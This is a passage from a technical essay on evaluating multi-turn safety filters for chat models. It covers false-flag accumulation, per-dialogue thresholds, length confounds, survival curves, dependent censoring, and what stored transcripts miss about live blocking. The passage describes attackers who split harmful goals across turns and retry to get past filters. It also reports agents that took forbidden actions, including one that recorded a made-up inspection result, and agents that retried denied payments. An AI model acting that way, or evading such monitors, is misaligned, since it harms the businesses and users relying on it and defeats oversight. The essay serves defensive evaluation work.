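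Screening both the query and the response gives the classifier two chances per turn to raise a false flag. If the false-flag rates are $f_q$ and $f_r$ and the errors are independent, the rate per turn is $f = 1-(1-f_q)(1-f_r)$. When both rates are 2%, $f$ is 3.96%, and a ten-turn dialogue has a 33.2% chance of at least one false flag, the same as a twenty-turn dialogue screened on one side.

It is sometimes realistic to assume that query and response filters make errors independently. In the Microsoft test of query and response screening, independent errors would have produced about 65 blocks among the 632 harmless prompts with both filters on, and there were exactly 65. That is a false-block rate of 10.3% per turn, which would give a 66% chance of at least one false block over ten independent turns. The rate should be much lower in ordinary conversations, because the test prompts were all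 about sensitive subjects.

Medical chat is a harder case because harmless questions often sound dangerous. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) reports false alarm rates of 45% and 16% for two classifiers on benign medical queries. Over four independent queries, the better classifier would flag half of patients with harmless questions at least once, and the worse one would flag 91%.

To keep the share of flagged $T$-turn dialogues at $\alpha$, an evaluator needs a per-turn flag rate of $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/T}$. If at most 1% of ten-turn dialogues may be flagged, the classifier can flag only about 0.1% of turns. At that rate, it takes about 20,000 harmless turns to observe 20 errors.

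### The same arithmetic for harmful dialogues

Repeated chances also help a weak classifier find harmful dialogues, though often too late to block the first harmful response. Suppose a dialogue has five harmful turns, and the classifier has an independent 30% chance of catching each. It flags at least one of them in $1-0.7^5$, or 83%, of such dialogues. But in 70% of all such dialogues it misses the first harmful turn, and the user receives that response.

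| Rule | Harmful responses delivered, out of five | Dialogues with at least one delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-only | 3.50 | 99.8% |
| Later-turns | 1.94 | 70.0% |
| Whole-dialogue | 0.84 | 16.8% |

The 83% is a detection rate and says little about prevention, especially if the first harmful response already contains everything the user wanted.

### Correlated scores within a dialogue

Errors within one dialogue are rarely independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses may use alarming words in every message, and a classifier that takes the whole history as input scores the same alarming sentence again at each turn. As a result, false positives cluster in a few dialogues.

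Suppose 10% of harmless dialogues concern a sensitive topic, and the classifier flags 20% of the turns in them and none in the rest. The average is still 2% per turn. Suppose also that it flags 60% of the turns in half of the harmful dialogues and none in the other half, which keeps the average for harmful dialogues at 30%.

| Result | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless ten-turn dialogues with a false flag | 18.3% | 8.9% |
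| Harmless turns lost, later-turns rule | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful five-turn dialogues with a flag | 83.2% | 49.5% |
| Harmful dialogues in which the first harmful response is delivered | 70% | 70% |
| Harmful responses delivered, later-turns rule | 1.94 | 2.83 |

Clustering therefore reduces the number of harmless users affected, but it leaves more harmful dialogues with no flag. Under the turn-only rule, the share of harmless turns lost and the number of harmful responses delivered stay the same, because both depend only on the average rate.

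In general, the share of harmless dialogues with a flag can range from $f$, if the same dialogues get a flag at every turn, to $fT$, if no dialogue gets more than one. For ten turns at 2%, that is 2% to 20%. The 18.3% figure, which assumes independent errors, is near the top of this range, so it works better as a cautious planning estimate than as a prediction. An evaluator with stored dialogues can count the ones that contain a flag instead of using the formula.

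Clustering also affects the margin of error. Two thousand turns from 200 dialogues carry less information than 2,000 turns from separate dialogues. Evaluators who estimate uncertainty by resampling should draw whole dialogues rather than individual turns.

### Setting the limit per dialogue

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, avoid the accumulation problem by defining a false alarm over the whole sequence. The evaluator takes the highest score in each of $n$ harmless dialogues and counts the number $k$ that reach a candidate threshold. In the notation used here, their simpler method picks the lowest threshold for which

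$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

With 200 harmless dialogues and a limit of 5%, at most nine may contain a flag. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 harmless dialogues, and with exactly 99, none may contain a flag.

The method works even when scores within a dialogue are correlated, because it treats each dialogue as one unit. It keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration samples, if future dialogues resemble those in the sample, including in length. A stricter version guarantees that the rate stays within the limit for most individual samples, but it usually needs more data.

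A well-chosen threshold can't make up for a weak classifier. When Schirmer and colleagues applied the method to Llama Guard on multi-turn red-teaming conversations, false alarms stayed under control, but recall levelled off below 80%.

### Time to detection

Two filters with the same recall can differ in how early they act. Time to detection measures this, but studies measure it from different starting points. To check whether a filter acted in time, an evaluator can subtract the turn number of the first harmful response from that of the first flag. If the filter screens responses, a result of zero or less means it stopped the harmful response before the user saw it.

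Schirmer and colleagues instead measure the fraction of the dialogue that has passed at the first correct alarm. An alarm at turn 4 counts as 0.5 in an eight-turn dialogue and 1.0 in a four-turn dialogue, even if the harm began at turn 4 in both.

The average turn of the first flag usually leaves out dialogues that the filter never flagged. In the example with five harmful turns, among the dialogues each classifier flags, the first flag comes at turn 2.3 on average for a classifier that catches 30% of turns and at turn 2.8 for one that catches 10%. These averages are only half a turn apart, but the weaker classifier misses 59% of the dialogues entirely, compared with 17% for the stronger one.

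A filter can also detect harm earlier just by flagging more turns, harmful or not. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) relates this to change-point detection, a branch of statistics in which statisticians first limit false alarms and then minimise the delay in detection. Comparisons between guardrail classifiers should likewise use the same false alarm rate.

The lack of a settled definition causes trouble in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* by Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026). They study Conversational Risk Accumulation, in which turns that look acceptable one by one add up to harm. Their filter tracks how far a conversation drifts from its opening, how much sensitive information it has revealed, and whether the chat model refuses less often. One version adds these signals with fixed weights. Another, CRA-Net, is a small neural network that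 learns to combine them. A variant, CRA-Net DA, has extra training to stop it relying on features of particular attack types.

On eight-turn test dialogues, the time to detection was 1.83 turns for CRA-Net and 3.65 for CRA-Net DA. Which filter is faster is unclear because the paper describes this measure in three ways. The results section describes CRA-Net's figure as turns before the end of the session, which would put its first flag around turn 6 and CRA-Net DA's around turn 4. The methods section defines the measure as turns remaining before the labelled start of the attack, while a later passage treats a higher number as a later warning. CRA-Net DA also flagged 29% of the harmless dialogues, compared with 0.8% for CRA-Net.

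### When length gives the answer away

Because flags add up over turns, a useless classifier can look useful if harmful dialogues are longer than harmless ones. A classifier that ignores the text and flags 5% of turns at random will flag about 40% of ten-turn dialogues and about 10% of two-turn dialogues. If the ten-turn dialogues are attacks and the two-turn dialogues are harmless, the classifier seems to have a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%.

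Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 dialogues. All 750 gradual attacks had three user turns, and all 1,050 comparison dialogues had one, so counting turns separated the groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful dialogue scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The fixed-weight filter's AUROC of 0.9999 on this dataset is therefore not evidence that it can detect harm.

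Many dialogues in the comparison group were also attacks, made directly in a single message. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.66 when asked to judge the full transcripts, possibly in part because it correctly recognised danger in both groups.

To remove the length difference, the team compared the 750 gradual attacks with 132 harmless three-turn conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of real users' chats. The fixed-weight filter's AUROC fell to 0.083, meaning it nearly always ranked the harmless conversation as more dangerous. The filter relied mainly on drift from the opening message, and ordinary users change the subject more than attackers do.

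CRA-Net, trained to ignore length, reached an AUROC of 0.992 on the same dialogues. The paper also reports that the classifier flagged 45% of the harmless dialogues at a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks. The two figures can't both describe the same data and threshold, because at that AUROC a threshold that just catches 90% of attacks can flag at most about 8% of harmless dialogues. The threshold probably came from other data, or one of the figures is wrong.

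Even when the dialogues were equally long, a model could learn to recognise their source, because the attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections. The team's own benchmark, CRA-Bench, deals with this better by pairing attacks with harmless dialogues of the same length on similar topics. Yet in one group, the attacks sought information about invented people, while the harmless dialogues discussed famous people such as Marie Curie. The name-counting software found more names in the harmless dialogues, and the fixed-weight filter's AUROC in that group was 0.16.

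### Thresholds from the wrong dialogues

CoSafe also produced an unusable threshold. The one-turn dialogues in the comparison group have no earlier message to drift from, and none scored above about 0.018 on the fixed-weight filter. A threshold of 0.018 therefore caught the attacks without flagging that group. But it also flagged all 120 harmless multi-turn ShareGPT conversations that Mishra and colleagues tested.

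They then set new thresholds on CRA-Bench to catch 90% of attacks, and tested about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations. The table covers a version with three attack types and reworded messages, and a larger version with five types. For the last two rows, they instead set the threshold on ShareGPT to limit false alarms to 1%.

| Filter | Dialogues used to set the threshold | Threshold | Harmless ShareGPT dialogues flagged |
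|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | CoSafe | 0.018 | 100% |
| CRA-Net | CRA-Bench, three attack types | 0.643 | 20% |
| CRA-Net DA | CRA-Bench, three attack types | 0.697 | 0% |
| CRA-Net | CRA-Bench, five attack types | 0.509 | 80% |
| CRA-Net DA | CRA-Bench, five attack types | 0.476 | 100% |
| CRA-Net | ShareGPT | 0.774 | at most 1% |
| CRA-Net DA | ShareGPT | 0.492 | 0% |

For CRA-Net DA with five attack types, raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut false alarms from 100% to zero. All the harmless scores must lie in that narrow band, so a slight change in the traffic could bring back every false alarm. The paper also reports that the same change raised recall from 90% to 100%. A higher threshold can't increase recall on the same dialogues, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or come from other data. The false alarm rates in the last two rows are optimistic because the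 team chose and tested the thresholds on the same conversations.

The table leaves out two sets of results. The first uses thresholds from the original wording of CRA-Bench, for which the paper's text and its own table disagree on whether CRA-Net DA's false alarm rate is 0% or 60%. The second is for the fixed-weight filter after recalibration. It has no false alarms, but its two new thresholds, 0.994 and 0.643, are the same as CRA-Net's, so the team may have applied the network's thresholds to a filter whose scores seldom go that high.

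A transferred threshold can also be too high. CRA-Net's ranking was still good (AUROC 0.919) on three-turn dialogues that combined CoSafe's human-written attacks with ShareGPT chats, but the threshold carried over from the synthetic dialogues caught only 21% of the attacks.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found a similar failure with a detector that reads a chat model's internal gradients and uses the highest score in the dialogue. They set a threshold using 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of them two turns long, and the detector flagged 8.7% of them. At the same threshold, it flagged 90.9% of 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, another public collection, sampled to match the lengths of the attacks.

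Length can account for only a small part of this increase. If errors are independent, a rate of 8.7% over two turns implies roughly 4.5% per turn, or 37% over ten turns. Reaching 91% would take about 52 turns. Content probably mattered more, since the synthetic chats covered subjects such as cooking and travel, while WildChat includes angry users, role-play and some real jailbreak attempts. A few of the flags were presumably also correct.

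Evaluators should therefore use realistic harmless dialogues with the same distribution of turn counts as the harmful ones. If they can't match the sets exactly, they can compare dialogues of equal length and average the results. Sheta and colleagues also recommend thresholds that account for length. In a simulation of a live filter, such a threshold may depend on the current turn number but not on the dialogue's final length, which a live filter would not yet know.

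### Survival curves for the first flag or failure

A single rate per dialogue hides when things go wrong. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a death or relapse, keeps this information. The event here can be the first flag or the first harmful response. If $n_t$ dialogues reach turn $t$ without the event and $d_t$ of them have it at that turn, the hazard is $h_t = d_t/n_t$. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still free of the event after turn $t$ is

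$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_k}{n_k}\right).$$

If the hazard is always $f$, this becomes $(1-f)^t$, the formula at the start of this section.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate can include dialogues of different lengths. Suppose 10 of 100 dialogues fail at turn 1, another 30 end safely there, and 12 of the remaining 60 fail at turn 2. Simple counting gives 78 dialogues without a failure, or 78%. Kaplan–Meier gives $0.9 \times 0.8$, or 72%, because it leaves the 30 dialogues that had no second turn out of the turn 2 failure rate. Those 30 are "censored", meaning the evaluator knows only that they were safe for as long as they lasted.

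In practice, the hazard (the chance of a failure at each turn) is rarely constant. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three chat models usually responded safely on the first turn, but the rate of safe responses fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. The hazard can also be higher at the start. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), AI agents had 20 chances to take a small reward now or wait for a larger one. About 17.6% gave in, including 6.2% at the first step. With a constant hazard and the same total, only 1% would have given in at that step.

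Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, used Kaplan–Meier curves to test a training method for chat models that accept images. Their attack dialogues had one to ten turns. GPT-5-nano scored each response for safety from −3 to 3, and a score below 2 counted as a failure. After ten turns, an estimated 4% of dialogues with the original model were still free of failures, compared with 71% after training.

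A score below 2 doesn't always mean harm, because a bare refusal scores 0 or 1 under the scoring guide. If only negative scores count as failures, survival is 9% for the original model and 80% for the trained one, so the improvement doesn't depend on penalising bare refusals.

The curves also correct for dialogues that end early. With the smaller original model, 18% of dialogues contained no unsafe response, but Kaplan–Meier survival to turn 8 was only 6%. After training, the two figures were almost equal, at 67.8% and 67.7%. This suggests that most of the trained model's failures came before many short dialogues had ended, although the two measures may define an unsafe response differently.

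### Why a block is not ordinary censoring

Kaplan–Meier assumes that censored dialogues would have failed at the same rate as those that continued. This assumption is plausible in SaFeR-Steer, where the number of turns was part of the test design. It does not hold when a guardrail classifier ends dialogues, because the classifier selects the ones that look dangerous.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 two-turn attacks, none of which produces a harmful response in turn 1. Without a filter, each of the 40 strong attacks would have an 80% chance of producing a harmful response in turn 2, and each of the 60 weak ones would have a 10% chance. The filter stops 30 strong attacks and 10 weak ones in turn 1 and flags nothing in turn 2.

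| | Strong attacks | Weak attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues at the start | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmful in turn 2 without a filter | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Blocked in turn 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Still open in turn 2 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Harmful responses delivered in turn 2 | 8 | 5 | 13 |

An evaluator who treats the 40 blocks as ordinary censoring gets a failure rate of 13 out of 60, or 22%, for the chat model. Its real rate without the filter is 38%. The estimate is too low because the filter blocked most of the strong attacks. Statisticians call this dependent censoring, and a larger sample doesn't correct it. The rate of delivered harm is a separate measure, at 13 out of 100 attempts.

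Even without a filter, a study that follows only dialogues that were safe at first has a similar selection effect. *TAF-MED* (2026), a three-turn medical safety test, measures how often a model gives unsafe guidance after a safe first response. Suppose model A's first response is unsafe in 60 of 100 scenarios, and it gives unsafe guidance later in 4 of the other 40. Model B's first response is unsafe in 5 scenarios, and it gives unsafe guidance later in 19 of the other 95. The later failure rate is 10% for A and 20% for B, but A gave unsafe guidance in 64 scenarios and B in only 24. *TAF-MED* reports how many dialogues had a safe first response for each model and the share with any unsafe response, so readers can spot such reversals.

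With stored dialogues, the evaluator doesn't have to censor a dialogue when the filter blocks it, so the chat model's failure curve can use all 100 dialogues. A separate count for the filter puts each dialogue into one of three groups at every turn: a harmful response has reached the user, a block came first, or neither has happened. In the example, the shares after turn 2 are 13%, 40% and 47%. The stored responses also show that 25 of the 40 blocked dialogues would have become harmful in turn 2. In a live test, those 40 dialogues end at turn 1, so the evaluator can't tell which blocks prevented harm.

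## What finished transcripts cannot show about a live filter

Stored dialogues contain no blocks, so they can't show how users and models react to being blocked. To know which results carry over to a live product, an evaluator has to separate what happens before the first flag from what happens after it.

### The part that live and stored dialogues share

Suppose a filter either passes a text unchanged or blocks it, and that neither the user nor the chat model behaves differently because the filter is there. Until the first flag, the user reads exactly what they would have read without a filter, and the model works from the same history. Write $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ for the texts of a dialogue in order, starting with the first query and the first response. If the filter has passed the first $k-1$ texts, then

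$$P_{\text{live}}(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}) = P_{\text{stored}}(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}).$$

Multiplying these probabilities from the first text onward shows that every opening, up to and including the first flagged text, is equally likely in both settings. The flagged text is included because the user or the model writes it before the filter reads it.

Evaluators can use stored dialogues to measure how many get flagged, when the first flag comes, whether the flagged text was harmful, and how much harm reached the user before the flag. A complete dialogue with no flag is equally likely with or without the live filter. Apart from sampling error, these results are correct for the live filter if the evaluator uses the same classifier and threshold and hides later turns from the classifier.

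After the first flag, a finished transcript no longer shows what would have happened under a live filter. In the scripted conversation from *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, the user wants help with a message to a friend and responds to the model's second draft with "perfect, bit shorter though". A user would not have written that reply if a filter had blocked the draft.

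### When the shared part is shorter

With streaming, a live filter can stop a response partway through, so the stored transcript may match the live conversation only up to that point. An evaluator can still find the point by scoring the response in pieces. If the product instead holds back each response until the check is complete, users wait longer and some may leave, which stored dialogues don't show.

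Finished transcripts are even less useful for evaluating filters that rewrite text or steer the model. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) trained a monitor that reads each query and can add an instruction for the chat model, such as to ask about the user's purpose or steer them toward a harmless goal. With Llama-3.1-8B as the chat model, the monitor intervened on 40% of turns in conversations with malicious simulated users, and the share of those conversations with a harmful response fell from 86% to 10%. An evaluator could not calculate that reduction from stored responses, because the model wrote them without the monitor's instructions. The live conversation matches the stored one only up to the first intervention, even if the monitor blocks no text.

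Guo and colleagues also tested ordinary guardrail classifiers, but a flag only added a warning to the chat model's instructions. When Llama Guard 3 screened queries to Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged half of the turns in the malicious conversations, yet 61% of those conversations still contained a harmful response. Counting each flag as a block would therefore misdescribe the system they tested.

First flags from dialogues with one chat model are also a poor guide to first flags with another. In that test, Llama Guard 3 flagged 50% of turns with Llama-3.1-8B, 29% with Qwen3-4B and 19% with GPT-5-mini. The simulated user based each query on the model's earlier answers, so the conversations diverged even though the users had the same plans. The warnings probably added to the difference.

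Users who know about the filter may behave differently from the start. Someone who expects it, perhaps because it blocked them before, might use coded language in their first message, while the user in the stored dialogue wrote openly. Stored dialogues are therefore better evidence about a user's first encounter with a filter they don't know about than about repeated attempts. The chat model can also behave differently if its system prompt mentions the filter, but evaluators can avoid this problem by generating the stored dialogues with the same system prompt.

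### What the blocking rules guess

The later-turns rule is accurate only if the user gives up at the first block. Tan and colleagues end the dialogue at the first trigger in both their live and offline gates, so neither gate shows what a manipulator does after a refusal.

The turn-only rule can overstate harm, because a user who hadn't received the first dangerous answer might not have asked the follow-up question. It can also understate harm, because a user might have reworded the blocked request and received the same information. The stored dialogue doesn't include a reworded request because the model answered the original one.

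### Bounds on the harm

An evaluator can avoid guessing by reporting the lowest and highest harm consistent with the stored dialogues. For example, among 100 dialogues in which the user wants something harmful, there might be 25 in which a harmful response reaches the user before any flag. In another 60, the first flag comes before any harmful response reaches the user. The remaining 15 have neither a flag nor a harmful response, such as when the chat model refuses every request.

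Write $a$ for the share with harm before any flag, $b$ for the share with a flag first, and $\rho$ for the share of these blocked users who still get a harmful response later. The share of dialogues with delivered harm is

$$D = a + \rho\, b .$$

| What blocked users do | $\rho$ | Dialogues with delivered harm |
|---|---|---|
| All of them stop | 0 | 25% |
| A fifth succeed later | 0.2 | 37% |
| All of them succeed later | 1 | 85% |

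The later-turns rule gives 25%, the lowest figure possible for this filter in a live product. The whole-dialogue rule gives an impossible 15% if 10 of the 25 dialogues with early harm get a flag afterwards. The turn-only rule gives a figure somewhere in the possible range. That figure is 60% if 35 of the 60 flagged dialogues contain a later harmful response that the filter missed, but the data don't make 60% any more likely than 40%.

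If only 70 of the 100 dialogues contain harm without a filter, an evaluator who lowers the upper bound to 70% is assuming that nobody succeeds with the filter who would have failed without it. That is plausible if everyone gets the same number of turns, but a block could prompt a user to find wording that also gets past the chat model's own refusals.

Collecting more dialogues doesn't narrow the range, because finished transcripts don't show what would happen after a block. With 100,000 dialogues in the same proportions, delivered harm could still be anywhere from 25% to 85%. Dependent censoring causes the same problem in survival curves.

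The range matters when evaluators compare filters. Suppose a second filter is tested on the same 100 dialogues. In 35, harm occurs before any flag, and in 20, the filter flags a turn before the harm. Under the later-turns rule, the first filter is better, with 25% harm against 35%. But if the same share $\rho$ of blocked users succeeds later with either filter, the totals are $25 + 60\rho$ and $35 + 20\rho$, and the second filter is better when $\rho$ is above 0.25. However, $\rho$ may differ between the filters because they block different users.

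### Attackers who try again

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called TurnGate on stored dialogues and in live conversations. It targets users who split a harmful goal into questions that each look harmless. After the chat model writes a response, TurnGate takes that response and the whole conversation as input, then either delivers the response or withholds it.

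For each harmful dialogue, the team labelled the first turn at which the user would have enough information to carry out the harmful goal, counting the response about to be shown. I call this the enabling turn. A block before it interrupts someone who doesn't yet have enough information, and a block after it is too late. The enabling turn depends on the chat model's answers as well as the user's questions, so vaguer answers to the same questions could delay or prevent it.

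The turn-only rule has another weakness. Suppose turn 4 is the enabling turn, but the filter blocks the response in turn 2. The label for turn 4 depends on the user having received the answer in turn 2. Without that answer, the information in turn 4 may no longer be enough to enable harm, but an evaluator who keeps the stored label would still count it as delivered harm.

To build the dataset, an automated attacker pursued 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity by questioning a chat model that had no filter. When a line of questioning led nowhere, the attacker went back and tried another. The team also generated dialogues for 400 harmless goals with similar vocabulary. Each goal had 20 dialogues, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless ones. A second language model checked that the information was sufficient at the enabling turn but not one turn earlier.

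The harmful dialogues stop at the enabling turn and contain only the successful line of questioning. They leave out the attacker's failed attempts, which are the best evidence of how it reacts to refusals.

The table shows results on stored dialogues from goals that the team had kept out of training.

| Filter | Blocked before the enabling turn | Blocked at the enabling turn | Missed | Harmless dialogues left alone |
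|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 40.9% | 41.4% | 17.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only queries | 29.6% | 29.2% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 9.2% | 12.0% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TurnGate had the advantage of training on dialogues from the same attacker and the same two subjects as the test dialogues. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50% of the harmful dialogues, compared with 21% after training on cybersecurity.

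Under the later-turns rule, TurnGate's delivered harm is 17.7%. But in 41% of the harmful dialogues, it blocked a user who didn't yet have enough information to do harm and might have continued in another way. In the live test, a blocked attacker can return to an earlier point in the conversation and take another route, much as a person can edit an earlier message in some chat products. The attacker also uses what it learned from failed attempts.

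With TurnGate in place, the attacker reached 26% of its goals using the smallest search budget, a single round of five attempts, and just under 68% using five rounds. At the largest budget, Qwen3Guard did little better than no filter.

The formula for the bounds gives a rough estimate of $\rho$, the share of blocked attackers who succeeded later. In the stored dialogues, $a$ is 17.7% and $b$ is the remaining 82.3%, since every harmful dialogue contains either a block or a miss. A delivered harm of 26% then implies that $\rho$ is about 10%, and 68% implies about 61%. These figures are only illustrative because the stored test contains only attacks that would have succeeded without a filter, while the live test counts goals, some of which might be unreachable even without one.

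Extra attempts alone could explain the increase, so it doesn't prove that the attacker learned to evade the filter. If each of five independent rounds had a 26% chance of success, the attacker would reach $1-0.74^5$, or 78%, of the goals, which is more than it achieved. The 26% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 39% if the live test used all 60 harmful goals in the test set.

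### Harmless users who recover

The later-turns rule can also overstate the burden on harmless users, because some blocks only delay them. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that handle customer service for a fictional shop. A language model played the customers and adapted its messages to the agent's replies. In some runs, a filter checked each action that would change the shop's records, such as a refund. After a block, the agent received an explanation and a suggested next step, and the conversation continued.

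One of the two filters, Policy-Guard, is a language model that reads the shop's policy, the conversation and the proposed action. In conversations with harmless customers, it blocked 374 actions:

| Blocked action | Number |
|---|---|
| Authorised, and passed later | 175 |
| Authorised, but never approved | 147 |
| Not authorised for the task | 52 |

The 175 flagged actions passed once the agent completed a missing step, such as asking the customer for confirmation. An evaluator who ran the filter on stored conversations would find the first flag but not the correction that followed. The 147 actions that never passed came from 101 conversations, 100 of which failed, so these blocks were harmful.

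Policy-Guard blocked something in 307 of the 1,242 harmless conversations, or 24.7%. Stored conversations would give about the same figure, because the figure depends only on the part before the first block. The later-turns rule would count all 307 as cut short. In the live test, however, only 174 tasks failed, so at least 133 of the 307 customers got what they wanted after a block. Without a filter, 91 tasks failed.

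Recovery hardly mattered for the other filter, Tool-Guard, which uses fixed checks. It blocked something in only 32 harmless conversations, and none of the blocked actions were authorised. An evaluator therefore can't apply one filter's recovery rate to another.

The attack conversations show why the customer has to be able to react to the agent. In one, a customer reports a damaged sofa, and the agent explains that an inspection and a pickup must come before a replacement. The customer then tells the agent to send the replacement without a pickup, as if the inspection had already happened. The agent ships the sofa and records a made-up inspection result. The customer could do this only because the agent had just described the procedure.

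A conversation can also become harmless after several refusals. In another attack, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected eight different arguments for sending store credit to a new email address. The customer then accepted a refund to an existing gift card, which the policy allowed, and Claude completed it. An evaluation that stopped at the first refusal would not have recorded this useful result.

Across six chat models, agents took forbidden or unauthorised actions in 17.3% of attack conversations without a filter, 8.4% with Tool-Guard and 6.6% with Policy-Guard. But Hashemi Rad and colleagues instructed the attackers to persist after refusals, so their test can't measure how many real people would give up. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users either escalating or stopping the interaction when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word. The wording of the block message may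 therefore affect $\rho$.

### Agents that react to a block

An agent can respond to a block without any new message from the user. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether AI agents make payments that a policy forbids. At one level of the test, the policy denied every payment, and agents made 9,385 denied calls in 4,960 runs, or about 1.9 per run. In a run recorded without the policy, the first payment could have gone through, so the transcript might contain none of these retries.

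Having an agent retry after a blocked action doesn't necessarily lead to a good result. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a small guardrail model classified about 91% of 12,000 stored test cases correctly. In a live simulation of agents using websites, it blocked 72% of the actions that broke the rules and had the agent try again. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%. After a block, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task.

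### Users who follow a script

A script makes live testing easier, because the evaluator doesn't need a person or a model to write the user's messages. The safeguarding study used one to test whether chat models respond differently when signs of distress come all at once or spread over a conversation. The everyday messages were the same in both cases, so differences in the responses could be attributed to how the user disclosed the distress.

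If the model asks how the user is feeling, the user's next message is still about dinner or rent. One of the 55 user turns that looked odd was a repeated request. The model had declined to help plan a trip because the first message showed signs of serious distress. The user later asked for the same help, and this time the model responded to the request.

Scripted messages that didn't fit the previous reply did little damage in a study without a filter, but the mismatch could be much worse with one. At least ten of the script's 25 messages comment on something in the previous reply, such as a recipe or a caption, and wouldn't make sense if a block had prevented that reply.

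A script can also make a user seem persistent by accident. In the trip example, the user asks again because the next scripted line repeats the request, and an evaluator might wrongly count the model's later help as evidence that persistent users get around refusals. A live run with a script tests only how the chat model and filter behave if the user ignores the block.

Replaying messages from an earlier conversation has a similar problem. *TurnFlow* (2026) compared replayed user messages with a simulated user who reacts to the chat model. The models passed 35.0% of tasks with replayed messages, fewer than with the reactive user. But the test became easier when fixed templates supplied the planned information at each turn. Removing the user's reactions can therefore make a chat model look worse or better, depending on what replaces them.

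### Continuing live from the first flag

An evaluator can filter finished dialogues and then continue the flagged ones live. The evaluator keeps each flagged dialogue up to the first flag, inserts the product's block message, and lets a simulated user continue from there with the chat model and the filter both running. Dialogues without a flag stay as they are.

The restart should copy the product closely. If the classifier flags a query, the evaluator discards the stored response, because a live model would never have written it. If the product keeps flagged text in the history, the restarted dialogue should keep it too. The simulated user should be able to give up, change the subject or reword the request, and to edit a message or open a new chat if the product allows it.

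This requires far fewer new turns than a full live run when flags are rare or come late. Suppose the filter flags 400 of 1,000 five-turn dialogues, with the first flag in turn 3 on average. That leaves an average of two turns per flagged dialogue, so the evaluator has to generate 800 new turns instead of 5,000. The simulated user may react differently each time, so a careful evaluator would run several continuations per flagged dialogue. Running five of each would raise the total to 4,000 turns and eliminate most of the saving.

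For comparisons of many filters, the evaluator can reuse the continuations. Once the block message is in place, the new dialogue is also a stored transcript, valid for any filter until that filter's next flag. Suppose the product shows the same message for a blocked query and a blocked response and keeps the query in the history. Then only the pattern of blocked turns affects what follows. In turn $t$, there are $2^{t-1}$ possible patterns of earlier blocks, so a complete tree of continuations has

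$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 2^{t-1} = 2^T - 1$$

turns. For five turns that is 31, or 31,000 for 1,000 dialogues. Those 31,000 turns would cover every classifier and threshold, while 120 separate live runs could require 600,000. For ten turns, the tree has 1,023 turns per dialogue, so the evaluator should generate only the branches that the filters under test actually reach.

Guo and colleagues use a similar tree to train their monitor. They try several interventions from the same point in a conversation and continue it separately after each one, so they can compare the consequences. An evaluator could compare a block with a pass in the same way. For agents, *OSGuard* uses one guardrail interface for stored decisions and live tasks, so such a test can run the same filter on both.

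#### How realistic the simulated user has to be

The new turns are only as informative as the simulated user, and chat models aren't naturally good at playing users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that prompted chat models are too cooperative as users and seldom end a conversation. They trained a model on about 344,000 real conversations to write the user's side, with a special marker for the end of the dialogue. GPT-4o's success rate on coding and maths problems was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when the trained model did.

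In the example with 60 blocked users, an error of the same size in $\rho$ would change delivered harm by about 10 percentage points. The direction of the error is hard to predict, because a simulated user who never leaves makes too many further attempts, while one who is too cooperative may accept a refusal that a real attacker would challenge. Training the simulator on ordinary conversations solves only part of this problem, because those conversations may include few reactions to the block message under test.

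The simulated user can also act on information that the real user only learned later in the dialogue. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a real user who accepts a Colombian voice for a voice assistant, has problems with it, and then asks for a Mexican one. The simulated user asks for the Mexican voice straight away. An evaluator who summarises a finished dialogue to give the simulator its goal can cause the same error. The evaluator can avoid this by summarising only the turns before the first flag, or by using a goal written before the dialogue began. The paper also describes a replay in which the simulated user responds to a refusal by asking for a different product. If that happens after a block, the evaluator may count a successful attack on the new goal as a failure of the filter on the original one.

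Malicious users are harder to simulate because safety-trained models may refuse to play them. In some of Hashemi Rad and colleagues' runs, the model playing the customer refused to act as an attacker, and the team discarded those runs. If refusals are more common for the most harmful goals, the remaining attacks are too mild. To avoid this problem, Guo and colleagues trained a separate model to play the user when training their monitor, but they acknowledge that simulated attackers don't capture the variety of real ones.

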